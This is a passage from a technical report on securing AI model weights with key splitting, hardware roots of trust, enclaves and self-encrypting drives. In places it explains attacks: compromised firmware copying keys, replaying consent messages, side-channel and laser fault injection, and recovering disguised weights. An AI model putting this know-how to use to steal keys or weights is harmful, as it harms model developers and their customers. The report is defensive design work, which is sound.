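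| Seed of a derived media key | the AES engine cannot take the seed from the vault |
| Random media key, when Caliptra creates it | no hardware path connects the random number generator to the AES engine |

A later chip could remove most of these exposures by adding connections that the current hardware lacks. Until then, an attacker who controls Caliptra's firmware during unlocking can copy every party's access key. The attacker still needs that particular chip to use the copied keys, because the hard epoch key stays in the vault.

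The last row is more serious. An attacker who is present when Caliptra creates a random media key gets the key itself and can decrypt the storage medium anywhere. Derived media keys avoid this because the firmware handles only a seed, and the final step turns that seed into the media key and writes it to the vault. Drive makers can choose either method, so a buyer worried about bugs in Caliptra's firmware should ask for derived keys.

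Caliptra lacks the same connection when it creates the temporary key for step 4, but the design works around this. The firmware reads a random number, and the hardware transforms it with the hard epoch key before storing the result in the vault, so the firmware knows the random number but not the temporary key.

### The extra layer around the media key

Encrypting a random media key under Z would not be enough to keep it from compromised firmware. The cipher mode for this, AES-GCM, combines the data with a stream of key bits by exclusive-or:

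ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ stream

plaintext = ciphertext ⊕ stream

Encryption and decryption are the same operation here, so Caliptra's AES engine can't distinguish a request to encrypt from a request to decrypt. When Caliptra first encrypts a media key, the engine has to return the result to the firmware. When Caliptra later decrypts the key, the result should go to the vault. Compromised firmware could submit the encrypted media key as data to be encrypted and get the plaintext back.

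L.O.C.K. prevents this with a second key D, which Caliptra derives from the chip's own secret at power-on:

stored key = GCM(Z, ECB(D, media key))

ECB, the simplest mode of AES, passes each block of data through the cipher itself, where encryption and decryption are different calculations. The hardware can therefore recognise a decryption with D, and it always sends the result to the vault. The firmware can still use the GCM trick to remove the outer layer, but it gets the media key still encrypted under D.

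Compromised firmware can't evade this rule by deriving D again and putting it in another vault slot, where the hardware would not enforce the rule. Caliptra derives D in its read-only boot code, from secrets that are no longer available when the replaceable firmware starts. ECB's usual weakness, that equal blocks of plaintext give equal blocks of ciphertext, hardly matters for a 64-byte random key.

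### Erasing a drive by burning fuses

The hard epoch key depends on a random 256-bit seed in fuses. To erase the drive, the MCU burns every fuse that holds the seed, so that all 256 bits have the same value. Caliptra can then no longer derive the hard epoch key, which makes every media key and all the data on the drive unusable. An attacker who takes a flash chip apart may recover a key that the drive firmware deleted, but the Open Compute Project considers it very difficult to recover a seed once every fuse is burned.

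Even if compromised firmware recorded the seed before the erasure, it cannot derive the old hard epoch key, because the derivation also needs a secret that only the boot code can use.

The maker gives each drive between 4 and 16 slots for seeds. A drive with four slots can be erased this way four times. The owner can then switch it permanently to a seed of all zeros. The drive remains usable, but after that it can be erased only by the weaker method of replacing the soft epoch key in flash.

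Caliptra can also report that an erasure has happened. A remote party sends a random number, and Caliptra returns a signed statement with the state of both epoch keys and the number of fuse erasures left. Caliptra itself determines the state of the hard epoch key, but it relays the drive firmware's report on the soft one. The Trusted Computing Group was still developing the format of the signed statement when the Open Compute Project last revised the specification.

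### The storage standard that goes with it

L.O.C.K. defines how the drive firmware communicates with Caliptra. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), dated 27 April, defines the standard commands that the host sends to the drive. It extends Opal, a standard for self-encrypting drives. Opal already let several users access the same data, but each could unlock it alone. The new feature set lets the drive require a secret from each of several parties, such as a cloud provider and its tenant.

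The standard calls each party's lock an AccessCondition. It has five operations:

| Operation | Needs the current access key? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `InitializeAccessCondition` | no | sets an access key on a condition that protects no data |
| `TestAccessKey` | yes | confirms which access key is in force |
| `ChangeAccessKey` | yes | replaces the access key |
| `EnableAccess` | yes | gives the party's consent |
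| `DisableAccess` | no | withdraws consent and locks the data |

The test guards against an attacker who could use a stolen PIN to replace a party's access key after setup but before the condition protects any data. The party sends the drive its encrypted access key and a random number. The drive returns a hash of the condition's identifier, the access key and the random number, which the party checks before anyone writes data.

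`DisableAccess` does not need the access key, so that a cloud provider can lock a tenant's data as soon as the tenant's virtual machine ends. In the model-weights example, the customer's administrators could be allowed to lock the developer's condition, but they could not enable it without the developer's access key.

A host may be able to get around this while the drive is running. The encryption ties each message to one operation and one condition, so a host cannot turn a test message into consent. But the `EnableAccess` message has no expiry other than its dependence on the drive's current HPKE key pair, so a host that recorded the message could probably send it again after someone had disabled access. The drive should therefore replace the key pair whenever a party withdraws consent. A full power cycle is safer because it also destroys the temporary packages.

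All conditions on a media key must be enabled before the drive can use the key, and the host must then unlock the data with its ordinary credentials. The set of conditions is fixed for the life of the media key. To add or remove a party, the drive has to generate a new media key, which destroys the existing data.

A lost access key has the same result. The data stays readable until someone or a reset disables the condition, and then nobody can unlock it again. The owner can give the condition a new access key, but only after giving up the data. For model weights, this only causes downtime, since resending a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes.

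A developer could split its access key among three holders outside the drive, using 2-of-3 Shamir sharing, so that the loss of one holder would not lock the drive. But some machine would then have to rebuild the key before encrypting it to the drive, and an attacker who broke into that machine could copy the key.

Buyers should also check how many parties a drive supports, since the standard requires only one AccessCondition. Large sites need a reliable key service. Each drive has its own key pairs, so after a power cut at a site with 100 servers and eight drives per server, every party would have to send 800 encrypted access keys.

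### Whether the firmware and the drives exist

The hardware design exists. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the release of Caliptra 2.1 on 15 October 2025 and said that it implements L.O.C.K.

The state of the firmware is less clear. A notice in the L.O.C.K. specification, still there after several revisions in 2026, says that nobody has written the firmware yet. CHIPS Alliance's more recent *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* lists the L.O.C.K. commands and defines a flag that shows whether a chip's firmware and hardware support them. The notice is probably out of date, but a specification can describe commands before anyone has finished the code. A buyer can check a particular drive by having its maker read the flag.

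CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* also lists L.O.C.K. as a feature of version 2.1. The same list gives a reduced mailbox size of 16 KiB in subsystem mode. An encrypted access key takes up about 2 kB, so it still fits in the smaller mailbox.

The Open Compute Project calls L.O.C.K. a "committed intercept" for storage products at Google and Microsoft, meaning that both companies have committed to adopting it in a coming generation of products. The drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop it. Neither the specification nor the October announcement gives a drive model or a delivery date, so a developer planning around L.O.C.K. should ask drive makers for both. The developer should also ask for the report from the independent security review that the Open Compute Project expects each product to go through.

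### Model weights on such a drive

L.O.C.K. would protect weights well against someone who steals a drive or buys a discarded one. Without the developer's access key, that person could not read the weights, even with the customer's PIN and the ability to run any firmware on the drive. L.O.C.K. would not slow down loading, because self-encrypting drives already encrypt at full speed and it only changes how the key reaches the drive's encryption engine.

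However, the developer will normally have already encrypted the weights under a weight key, so the drive's encryption is only a second layer. It is most useful for sensitive data that the customer's machine writes to disk without encrypting it first, such as logs of users' requests.

The drive cannot replace the weight key, because it gives plaintext to a host allowed to read it. Suppose the developer stored the weights unencrypted on a L.O.C.K. drive and sent its access key every morning. Once the drive was unlocked, an administrator on the customer's host could copy the file with an ordinary command, without learning the media key. At 5 GB per second, copying a terabyte would take a little over three minutes.

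The developer cannot prevent this by checking certificates, because they identify the drive and its firmware but not the host. The developer's server could also require attestation from a computing enclave on the host before sending its access key. But the drive itself would not check for this attestation, and other software on the host might still be able to read the unlocked data. The weights therefore have to stay encrypted until they are inside the recipient enclave. A signed report that the drive has been erased does not rule out copies that the host made earlier.

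In L.O.C.K., outside parties hold the secrets and decide whether to release them, and the Caliptra chip receives and combines them. Caliptra therefore acts as the recipient enclave rather than as a share holder, but it passes the resulting key to an encryption engine instead of running a model. AI accelerators could use a similar hardware path for weight keys.

The L.O.C.K. commands cannot turn the chip into a share holder. They return multi-party keys and media keys only in encrypted packages that the same chip can open, and a media key can otherwise go only to the drive's encryption engine. No command checks another machine's attestation and encrypts a secret to that machine. The developer would still need a separate device, such as an HSM or an OpenTitan chip, to hold its access key. That device would have to check the drive's certificates before each release, which is simpler than checking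 a processor, eight GPUs and a virtual machine image.

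## Root-of-trust chip or computing enclave as the share holder

A developer can use a root-of-trust chip or a computing enclave to hold a key share. An OpenTitan chip runs only its owner's firmware, and outside experts have attacked production chips with lasers to test them. An enclave can run a complete verifier, keep copies of its share on several machines and take part in protocols that replace old shares. A good arrangement will probably use both, but no choice of holders lowers the risk at the recipient enclave.

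| Property | OpenTitan | MCU with Caliptra | Computing enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that can read the share | the owner's firmware | the MCU's firmware, including the chip maker's drivers | one program, or a whole virtual machine with its operating system |
| Other programs on the same hardware | none | other blocks' firmware on the same chip | the host's software and often other customers' programs |
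| Working memory | inside the chip | inside the chip | separate memory chips, encrypted |
| Physical attacks | in the threat model, even with the package open | in the threat model only while the package is closed | mostly outside the threat model |
| Full verifier and multi-party protocols | possible, but cramped | possible, but cramped | yes |
| Speed | enough for start-ups | enough for start-ups | thousands of requests per second |
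| After a power cut | share still in flash | share still in flash | memory empty; needs a copy elsewhere |

The chip's speed rarely matters, because a machine needs its shares only when it starts. If a chip took one second per release, 100 servers could restart in under two minutes. A fleet of 10,000 would take almost three hours, so a large operator would need several chips or an enclave.

### Code, neighbours and memory

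The first argument for the chip is that few programs can run on the hardware that holds the share. An enclave, by contrast, runs on a processor that also runs software an attacker may control, and both use the same caches, which are small, fast memories inside the processor. By timing its own memory accesses, a hostile program can sometimes infer which addresses the enclave has used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists shared caches as a common route for attackers and discusses moving trusted functions to a separate component.

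Careful programming closes part of this gap. A share holder performs only a few kinds of operation, and its developer can write it so that the memory addresses it uses do not depend on the share. The messaging service Signal does this in SVR3, its system for recovering users' keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. An enclave can also be smaller than a whole virtual machine. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, and the decrypting enclave in Jegan and colleagues' SGX prototype had only about 1,000 lines of code. OpenTitan firmware with a certificate parser could easily be longer.

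The enclave's reliance on external memory is harder to fix. Someone with physical access can fit an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket, and replace an encrypted page with an older copy. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker can do this undetected. If the enclave holds a key share, the old page could contain last month's list of revoked machines. To do the same to OpenTitan, the attacker would have to get inside the chip.

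### Physical tests of OpenTitan

OpenTitan's designers assume an attacker has the chip on a laboratory bench. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the designs, describes how the project tests resistance to such attacks in *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework*. In side-channel analysis, the tester records the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions and looks for patterns that depend on the key. In fault injection, the tester uses a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a brief voltage change to make the chip flip a bit or skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned firmware. The project has published more than 230 tests, which a buyer can repeat.

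*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests that Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, ran on engineering samples and production chips. The team etched and milled the packages to expose the silicon. It located the security-critical areas by the faint light that working circuits emit, then took side-channel measurements and injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. Its targets included the main processor, the memory, the big-number engine and the other cryptographic engines. For each component, the team examined whether an attacker could extract keys or change a program's course.

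Fraunhofer AISEC concludes that OpenTitan's security model is robust and suits a wide range of uses. Its published account doesn't give the number of measurements, the success rates or a list of weaknesses. The evaluation is good evidence that experts attacked the production chip with the right equipment, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much effort extracting a share would take. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, which have an interest in the result. A certificate would assure buyers of a defined level of resistance to attack. lowRISC describes AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis under the international Common Criteria standard, as a goal.

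Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack on a different open-source security chip. A team used a laser to bypass the firmware signature check on commercial samples. The team could then run any firmware, but the hardware that stored the chip's secrets still protected them well. This does not show that the attack would work on OpenTitan. If it did, a key share might be more exposed than the secrets in TROPIC01, because the firmware holding the share must be able to decrypt it.

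### Caliptra's threat model and audit

CHIPS Alliance sets a lower bar for Caliptra. Its threat model covers attackers who measure the chip's emissions, disturb its power supply or pour liquid nitrogen over it. The model excludes any attack that requires removing the package lid, so most of Fraunhofer AISEC's work on exposed silicon would be out of scope. For attacks in scope, CHIPS Alliance only recommends countermeasures and leaves the physical design to the chip maker. Two processors with identical Caliptra code can therefore differ in how well they resist an attack, so a buyer needs test results for the particular product.

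In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh recovered parts of the private key from Caliptra's post-quantum signing engine by recording its power consumption. The attack used 10,000 recordings and had a success rate of 99.99%. They tested a late-2024 version of the engine on a reprogrammable chip, not a finished product. That version signed without fresh randomness, and using it would have made the attack much less effective.

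An attacker with a complete signing key could impersonate the chip and receive a share meant for it. Caliptra's certificates also have an elliptic-curve signature, so the attacker would have to steal a second key if the developer checks both signatures.

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Caliptra's boot code and firmware, but not its silicon. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to do the audit, and the testing took 30 person-days. The auditors reported 26 findings: none critical, two high, five medium, six low and 13 informational. By mid-October 2023, the Caliptra team had fixed all but one informational finding, whose risk it accepted.

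One of the two serious flaws came from shared hardware. Caliptra checked new firmware with a hashing engine that other blocks on the chip could also use. A lock was meant to prevent interference, but Caliptra did not acquire and confirm the lock in a single step. A hostile block that interfered at the right moment could make Caliptra check a clean image while loading a malicious one. A root-of-trust chip inside a larger processor is therefore also exposed to attacks from the processor's other blocks.

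The auditors praised the team for writing the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one minor memory-corruption bug. But the code had hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot check everything, and the auditors did not have time to review them all. They also found that only parts of the boot code had defences against fault injection, and recommended adding protection in hardware. The audit predates the cryptographic mailbox and the MCU's firmware, the two parts that would handle a key share.

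The case for enclaves is weakest when it comes to physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. An OpenTitan chip therefore looks like the better holder on the premises of a customer the developer wants to guard against. In a guarded data centre whose operator the developer trusts, the enclave's other strengths may count for more.

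### Signal's recovery system

One of those strengths is that enclaves already hold shares for a large service. Signal users who lose their phones can recover a secret by entering a PIN. Signal's recovery system, SVR3, splits that secret among Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's cloud, and Nitro enclaves in AWS. Reconstructing the secret requires all three shares, so an attacker who breaks two types of enclave and takes over the clouds they run in still learns nothing about it.

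Connell and colleagues report that a recovery takes 365 milliseconds and that the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. As of July 2024, Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still rolling out the full one.

Signal stores each share in the memory of several enclaves within the same cloud so that the failure of one machine doesn't destroy the secret. These enclaves also count wrong PIN guesses and agree on every change through a consensus protocol. Since they write nothing to disk, an attacker can't restore an old file to get more guesses. The protocol stays correct even if someone with physical access rolls back the memory of two enclaves in a cluster at once. A small chip needs fuses or internal flash to record the latest version of its release policy, but an enclave in a cluster can rely on the other members for that record.

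SVR3 also handles software updates without passing data from the old version of the program to the new one. The user's phone, which has its own copy of the secret, checks the new version and stores the secret again. A model developer could do the same, because it normally still has the weight key. Each new version of a share holder would start empty, and the developer would send it a share after checking its attestation, so attackers would have no upgrade mechanism to abuse.

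### TeeDAO and changing groups of enclaves

SpliTEE, the library for threshold decryption, showed that enclaves can compute with shares. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for the group of holders to manage itself over months or years. Its holders run on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, the processor maker Hygon's technology for isolating virtual machines.

The enclaves check each other's attestation evidence and regularly fetch the processor makers' lists of vulnerable versions. They can remove a member whose version is listed and suspend one whose evidence is too old. Every member checks the evidence for a proposed membership change before the group accepts it, so someone who steals one administrator's password can't add a hostile machine. When the membership changes, the remaining and new members replace all the shares.

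A root-of-trust chip would struggle to do all this. The prototype has 10,353 lines of C++, and each test server had 32 GB of memory, about 240,000 times as much as OpenTitan has. The program may not need that much memory, but it needs code for networking, consensus and several attestation formats.

Xu and colleagues measured how long a group storing 1,000 secrets takes to restore one member's shares or to move all the shares to a new set of members:

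| Group | Restore a member | Change the membership |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TDX enclaves | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| 7 enclaves of three types | 2.6 s | 5.5 s |
| 31 TDX enclaves | 15.7 s | 36.2 s |

These times would be acceptable for weight keys, but they were measured on a test network where a message and its reply took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Holders in different cities would wait much longer for each other. But a developer with only a few weight keys would have fewer shares to move.

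In both mixed test groups, a single flaw that exposed all the TDX enclaves would have been enough to reveal every secret. TeeDAO uses groups of 3k + 1 members in which any k + 1 shares reveal a secret, so two shares are enough in the group of four and three in the group of seven. Two of the four members ran on TDX, as did three of the seven.

No such group can avoid this problem with only three types of enclave. If each type had at most k members, the group would have at most 3k members, one fewer than it needs. TeeDAO can limit the number of members of each type, but that limit protects the group against the failure of an entire type only if the group has at least four types.

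### Refreshing shares without changing the key

The arithmetic for replacing shares is simple. In the earlier Shamir example, the secret was 11 and the three shares, modulo 17, were 16, 4 and 9. To refresh them, the holders jointly draw a random line that passes through zero, such as g(x) = 3x, and each holder adds its own value:

16 + 3 = 2, 4 + 6 = 10, 9 + 9 = 1 (mod 17)

The new shares lie on the line 11 + 8x, which still crosses the vertical axis at 11. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 10 × 16 + 8 × 1 = 168, which is 15 modulo 17, not 11. To get the secret, the thief has to steal enough shares between one refresh and the next. All the holders should contribute to g, because a thief who knew g could convert an old share into a new one.

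A similar trick gives a replacement holder its share. Suppose holder 2 fails after the refresh. Holders 1 and 3 draw a random line that is zero at 2, such as h(x) = 4(x − 2), and add its values to their shares:

2 − 4 = 15, 1 + 4 = 5 (mod 17)

They send the results to the new holder, which averages them to get the missing share, (15 + 5)/2 = 10. The new holder doesn't learn the other two shares, and nobody has to rebuild the key.

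Either root-of-trust chip could do this arithmetic in its firmware. Checking each other's attestation and agreeing on which refresh is the latest would be harder. A model developer can avoid both problems because it already knows the weight key, so it can draw a new random line through the same key and send each holder a new share. TeeDAO's more complicated method is most useful for secrets that nobody should hold in full.

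Refreshing helps only if the holders erase their old shares. It also does nothing about a thief who already has the weight key.

### Dead chips and backups

If a chip fails, nobody can recover the share it held, even from a sealed backup, because no other chip can open the backup. Sealed backups protect only against damaged storage.

A 2-of-3 split still works after one chip dies, but somebody has to notice and replace it before a second one dies. Having two dead chips at once would cause downtime, though the weights would not be lost. Suppose each chip has a 2% chance of dying each year, independently of the others. If the developer always replaces a dead chip within a week, the chance of having two dead chips at once is about 0.005% a year. If nobody checks until the end of the year, the chance is about 0.12%, roughly 25 times as high.

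An enclave loses its memory every time its server restarts, which happens far more often than a chip fails. To keep its share through a restart, it needs live copies on other machines, as in SVR3, or a sealed file on disk. Each live copy gives an attacker another machine to break into for the same share, while a sealed file needs protection against rollback.

Backups also undermine refreshing. If each of three holders has a backup of last year's share, an attacker who opens two of these backups gets the key, no matter how many refreshes have happened since. On OpenTitan, sealing the new share under a newer key version doesn't solve this, because the hardware lets current firmware derive the older keys. A developer who refreshes shares should therefore avoid backing them up and rely on spare holders instead.

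### Why splitting can't go below the recipient's risk

A thief can get the weight key by breaking into the recipient enclave or by collecting enough shares from the holders. If r is the chance of a successful break-in at the recipient and q is the chance of getting enough shares, and the two are independent, the chance of losing the key is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the recipient and each holder have a 5% chance of being broken. With one holder, P is 9.75%. With a 2-of-3 splitting, the thief needs at least two holders:

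q = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

P is then 5.7%. A 3-of-5 splitting lowers it by about 0.6 percentage points, to 5.1%, but no splitting can lower it below the recipient's own 5% risk. Cutting the recipient's risk from 5% to 4% would lower P by about one percentage point. Once a developer has a sound 2-of-3 splitting, making the recipient safer is probably a better use of money than adding holders.

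These results assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose instead that part of each holder's 5% risk comes from a common cause that breaks all three holders at once:

| Risk from the common cause | Chance of losing two or more of three holders | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

In the last row, three holders are no better than one.

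### Common causes of failure

A shared operator is the easiest common cause to overlook. Blockdaemon, which sells wallet software that protects key shares, has three policy nodes in its system. On Azure, all three use the same container service and AMD technology, so a rogue insider at the cloud provider or a flaw in AMD's design might affect all of them. Signal uses three cloud providers but manages the software in all three itself. It reduces this risk by publishing the code and having users' phones check each enclave's attestation before they send any secrets.

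A shared firmware signing key can also expose several shares at once. Suppose a developer owns three OpenTitan chips in three buildings and signs their firmware with one key. Someone who steals that key and can install updates could load firmware that leaks each chip's share. Separate signing keys, kept by different people, would prevent this.

Three holders on different hardware may also run the same verifier program. If they do, a malformed certificate that gets past one of them will get past the other two, and the attacker doesn't have to break any hardware. Having separate teams write the verifiers would help, though teams that work from the same specification may make the same mistakes. An easier precaution in a 2-of-3 split is to have two of the holders accept only enrolled machines, which doesn't require a complicated parser.

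Chips from different vendors do not always fail independently either. Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different enclave types are uncorrelated, but according to the October 2025 press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, one physical attack, TEE.fail, defeats Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's protections. The attacker still needs access to the hardware, so putting the share holders in different buildings under different operators restores some independence.

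A weakness that a holder shares with the recipient adds less to the total risk, because a thief who breaks the recipient gets the key anyway. But it can prevent the developer from reacting in time. If researchers announce a flaw in TDX, holders on other hardware can refuse all TDX machines until the operators fix them, but a holder that runs on TDX may already have leaked its share.

For a model in a customer's building, a sensible 2-of-3 split might place one key share in a developer-owned OpenTitan chip on site, one in a cloud enclave and one in an HSM at a third company. Someone who took over the building could then get at most one share from the holders, but the recipient enclave, which is in the same building, would still be at risk.

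### No published example for model weights

No published system appears to use root-of-trust chips to hold shares of a weight key. The closest is *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI accelerators in small devices outside data centres. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then uses the device's public key to encrypt that key together with a hash of the application allowed to use it. A security processor in the device decrypts the key, checks the application and loads the key into a decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator. Other software never has access to the key, but the security processor receives all of it, so it is a recipient, not a share holder. SVR3 and TeeDAO split secrets among several holders, but the holders are enclaves rather than root-of-trust chips, and the secrets are not weight keys.

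## What no share holder can protect after the key is rebuilt

Share holders can stop a thief from collecting the weight key piece by piece, but they have no control over the machine that receives the pieces. The argument for why this matters has four steps:

1. Ordinary inference needs plaintext weights on the machine that does the computation.
2. A root-of-trust chip cannot do the computation.
3. The weights, and usually the weight key, are therefore in plaintext on some other machine.
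4. Nobody can undo the copying of weights or keys.

If all four are true, the arrangement is at most as secure as the machine that runs the model. Researchers have tried to get around this limit by computing on encrypted or disguised weights, and by keeping the key inside hardware that software cannot read. None of these methods yet protects a large language model at a practical speed. The arrangement may be even less secure than that machine, because a thief who can forge attestation doesn't have to break into the developer's machine.

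### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, a machine could run the model without decrypting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for this in 2025. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) still describes it as often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly.

One reason is that encrypted weights take up far more memory. CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic, packs N/2 numbers into a ciphertext of 2N coefficients, so each number takes up four coefficients. If a coefficient is 800 bits long, which is plausible for a calculation with many steps, an encrypted weight takes up 400 bytes instead of one. By this rough calculation, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would grow from one terabyte to 400 and fill about 2,200 B200 GPUs instead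 of six. Shorter coefficients would save memory, but the arithmetic on each number would still be far slower than ordinary multiplication.

The model's answers would also come out encrypted, and somebody would have to decrypt every one. Share holders could do this by partial decryption. However, the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights, so an attacker could send the holders an encrypted weight and call it an answer. The holders would need proof that each ciphertext came from running the model, and producing that proof would require another large computation.

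Multi-party computation splits the weights themselves. In the simplest version, two machines hold random-looking matrices A and B that add up to a weight matrix W. Each multiplies the same input x by its own matrix:

Wx = Ax + Bx

Neither machine ever has W. But if the machines openly added their results after each layer, anyone who saw enough inputs and outputs could work out W by solving linear equations. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, 4,096 independent inputs are enough. The machines therefore have to keep the intermediate results split too, and exchange messages for every step that isn't an addition or multiplication by a known number. With 60 layers, ten exchanges per layer and 10 milliseconds per exchange, the exchanges for a single token would take six seconds.

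Each machine also needs room for a share at least as large as the model. A customer who controls both machines can add A and B to recover the model, so multi-party computation can't protect a model that runs entirely in the customer's building.

### Disguised weights on an untrusted GPU

Many phones, laptops and older servers have a CPU enclave but no confidential GPU. For these machines, researchers have proposed giving the GPU disguised weights and keeping the secret of the disguise in the enclave. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the enclave corrects the result.

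In one scheme that Saini and colleagues examine, TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W into a secret order. The enclave has to shuffle each input a in the same way. To keep the GPU from discovering the order by comparing inputs before and after the shuffle, the enclave first adds a random mask m. It later removes the effect of the mask from the GPU's answer:

(a + m)W − mW = aW

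Calculating mW for a new mask takes as much work as calculating aW, which designers wanted the enclave to avoid. They therefore calculate mW in advance for a small set of masks and combine these at random for each request. The resulting masks look random but are all mixtures of the same few, and an attacker who watches enough requests can separate them from the data.

Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in about six minutes. They report that the attack also works on models with 405 billion parameters. It does not require any flaw in the enclave. A related attack defeats Soter and TSQP, two schemes that use precomputed values to check the GPU's calculations.

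*ArrowCloak*, a 2025 scheme, was a response to an earlier attack. Shuffling and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix leaves their directions unchanged, so an attacker could match them to the columns of the public model from which the developer had started. ArrowCloak changes the directions by adding a multiple of one secret vector v to every column:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is the original column, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. Because v is the same for every column, it leaves a pattern across the matrix. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used that pattern to remove the disguise without querying the model. They tested six combinations of model and task and recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order in each. For three classification models, the reconstructions gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of test inputs. Using more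 secret vectors weakened the attack. With 512, agreement on one task fell to 48%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order.

The attack needs the public model that the developer fine-tuned, so it does not threaten a model trained from scratch in private. The models were also small by current standards. Even so, somebody broke the defence after about a year. Its designers had argued that it rested on a well-known hard problem, but Liu and colleagues show that this argument was wrong.

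*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that neither attack targeted. The scheme hides each weight matrix between two random ones and involves the enclave only at the start and end of each request. *Amulet* offers a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. In tests on models up to GPT-2, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection. A confidential GPU usually slows inference far less, so a developer with access to one has little reason to use disguised weights, even if the proof holds.

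Limited storage and bandwidth make a root-of-trust chip a poor fit for inference under these schemes, even though the trusted side only adds and removes masks. For LLaMA-3 8B, the masked step takes 14,336 numbers as input and outputs 4,096 in each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, one precomputed mask and its effects would take up about 1.2 MB, which is more than OpenTitan's flash can hold, and the scheme needs several masks. Transferring the numbers over the chip's 25 MB/s link would also limit the model to about ten tokens per second for a single user.

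### Keeping the key inside a decryption engine

The weights have to be readable where the computation happens, but the key doesn't. In L.O.C.K., the key goes straight into the drive's encryption engine. *Tessera* applies a similar idea to AI accelerators in phones, vehicles and other small devices, where the CPU and the accelerator share memory. The paper demonstrates the danger on an unprotected device of this kind, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, where ordinary administrator rights were enough to copy every weight of three small models out of the shared memory.

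The device's security processor decrypts the model key with an RSA private key stored in fuses that no other component can access. It then loads the model key into a decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator. Before loading the key, it checks which certificate signed the application requesting the model. An old version of the application with a known flaw would pass this check if the same certificate had signed it, so the device also needs protection against rollback.

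The engine fetches encrypted weights in lines of 64 bytes and decrypts each line with a stream of key bits that depends on the line's address:

stream = AES(key, nonce ‖ ⌊address/64⌋)

weights = ciphertext ⊕ stream

The nonce is a number used for only one model. Because the stream doesn't depend on the ciphertext, the engine can calculate it while the memory fetches the data. On three test platforms, AES took 4 to 17 nanoseconds in software, while a memory access took 39 to 72. Decrypting each line only after it arrived would reduce throughput on the Jetson Xavier to 72% of the maximum, whereas calculating the stream during the fetch should preserve about 98.5%.

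*Tessera* projects its headline figure, 98.4% of the memory's full speed or 22.1 GB per second, from such measurements rather than from a test of a finished chip, and its model leaves out effects such as competition for the memory. The published formula also needs correcting because it supplies only one input per 64-byte line. AES produces 16 bytes of stream at a time, so each line needs four different inputs. Numbering the 16-byte blocks instead of the lines would fix this, but one nonce would then cover 64 GiB rather than 256 GiB, so a terabyte model would need 15 nonces.

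The idea might work in data centres too. *Tessera* estimates that an engine handling 22.4 GB per second would take up 0.04 mm² of silicon and use 90 milliwatts. A B200 reads its memory at about 8 TB per second, so it would need about 360 such engines. Together they would take up about 14 mm² and use 32 watts, a small fraction of the power the GPU already uses.

The part of the model that the accelerator is working on remains in plaintext. The accelerators considered in *Tessera* have 2 to 4 MB of internal memory, which the hardware erases within about 10 microseconds when another program takes over. But the permitted program reads the plaintext weights and could copy them out piece by piece if it had a suitable flaw. *Tessera* also assumes that attackers do not open the chip, induce faults in it or measure its power consumption. The design does not detect altered weights, so someone who can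 write to the memory could change the model's behaviour. *Tessera* calls this the most important gap to close before production.

Keeping the key in the engine is still a real improvement, because a 32-byte key is much easier to steal than a terabyte of weights. The encrypted file is on ordinary disks in the customer's building, so anyone who gets the key has the whole model almost at once. If the key never leaves the engine, the thief has to extract the plaintext weights through the running machine. With an output limit of 1 MB per second, enforced by hardware the compromised program can't change, extracting a terabyte would take more than 11 days.

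### Why changing the key comes too late

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Holders can withhold their shares the next time the model starts up, but a thief with a plaintext copy no longer needs those shares.

A thief who has only the weight key and the encrypted file is just as hard to stop. Replacing the outer key leaves the weight key the same, so the stolen key still works. Replacing the weight key means encrypting the whole terabyte again, and the thief can still decrypt the old file with the old key.

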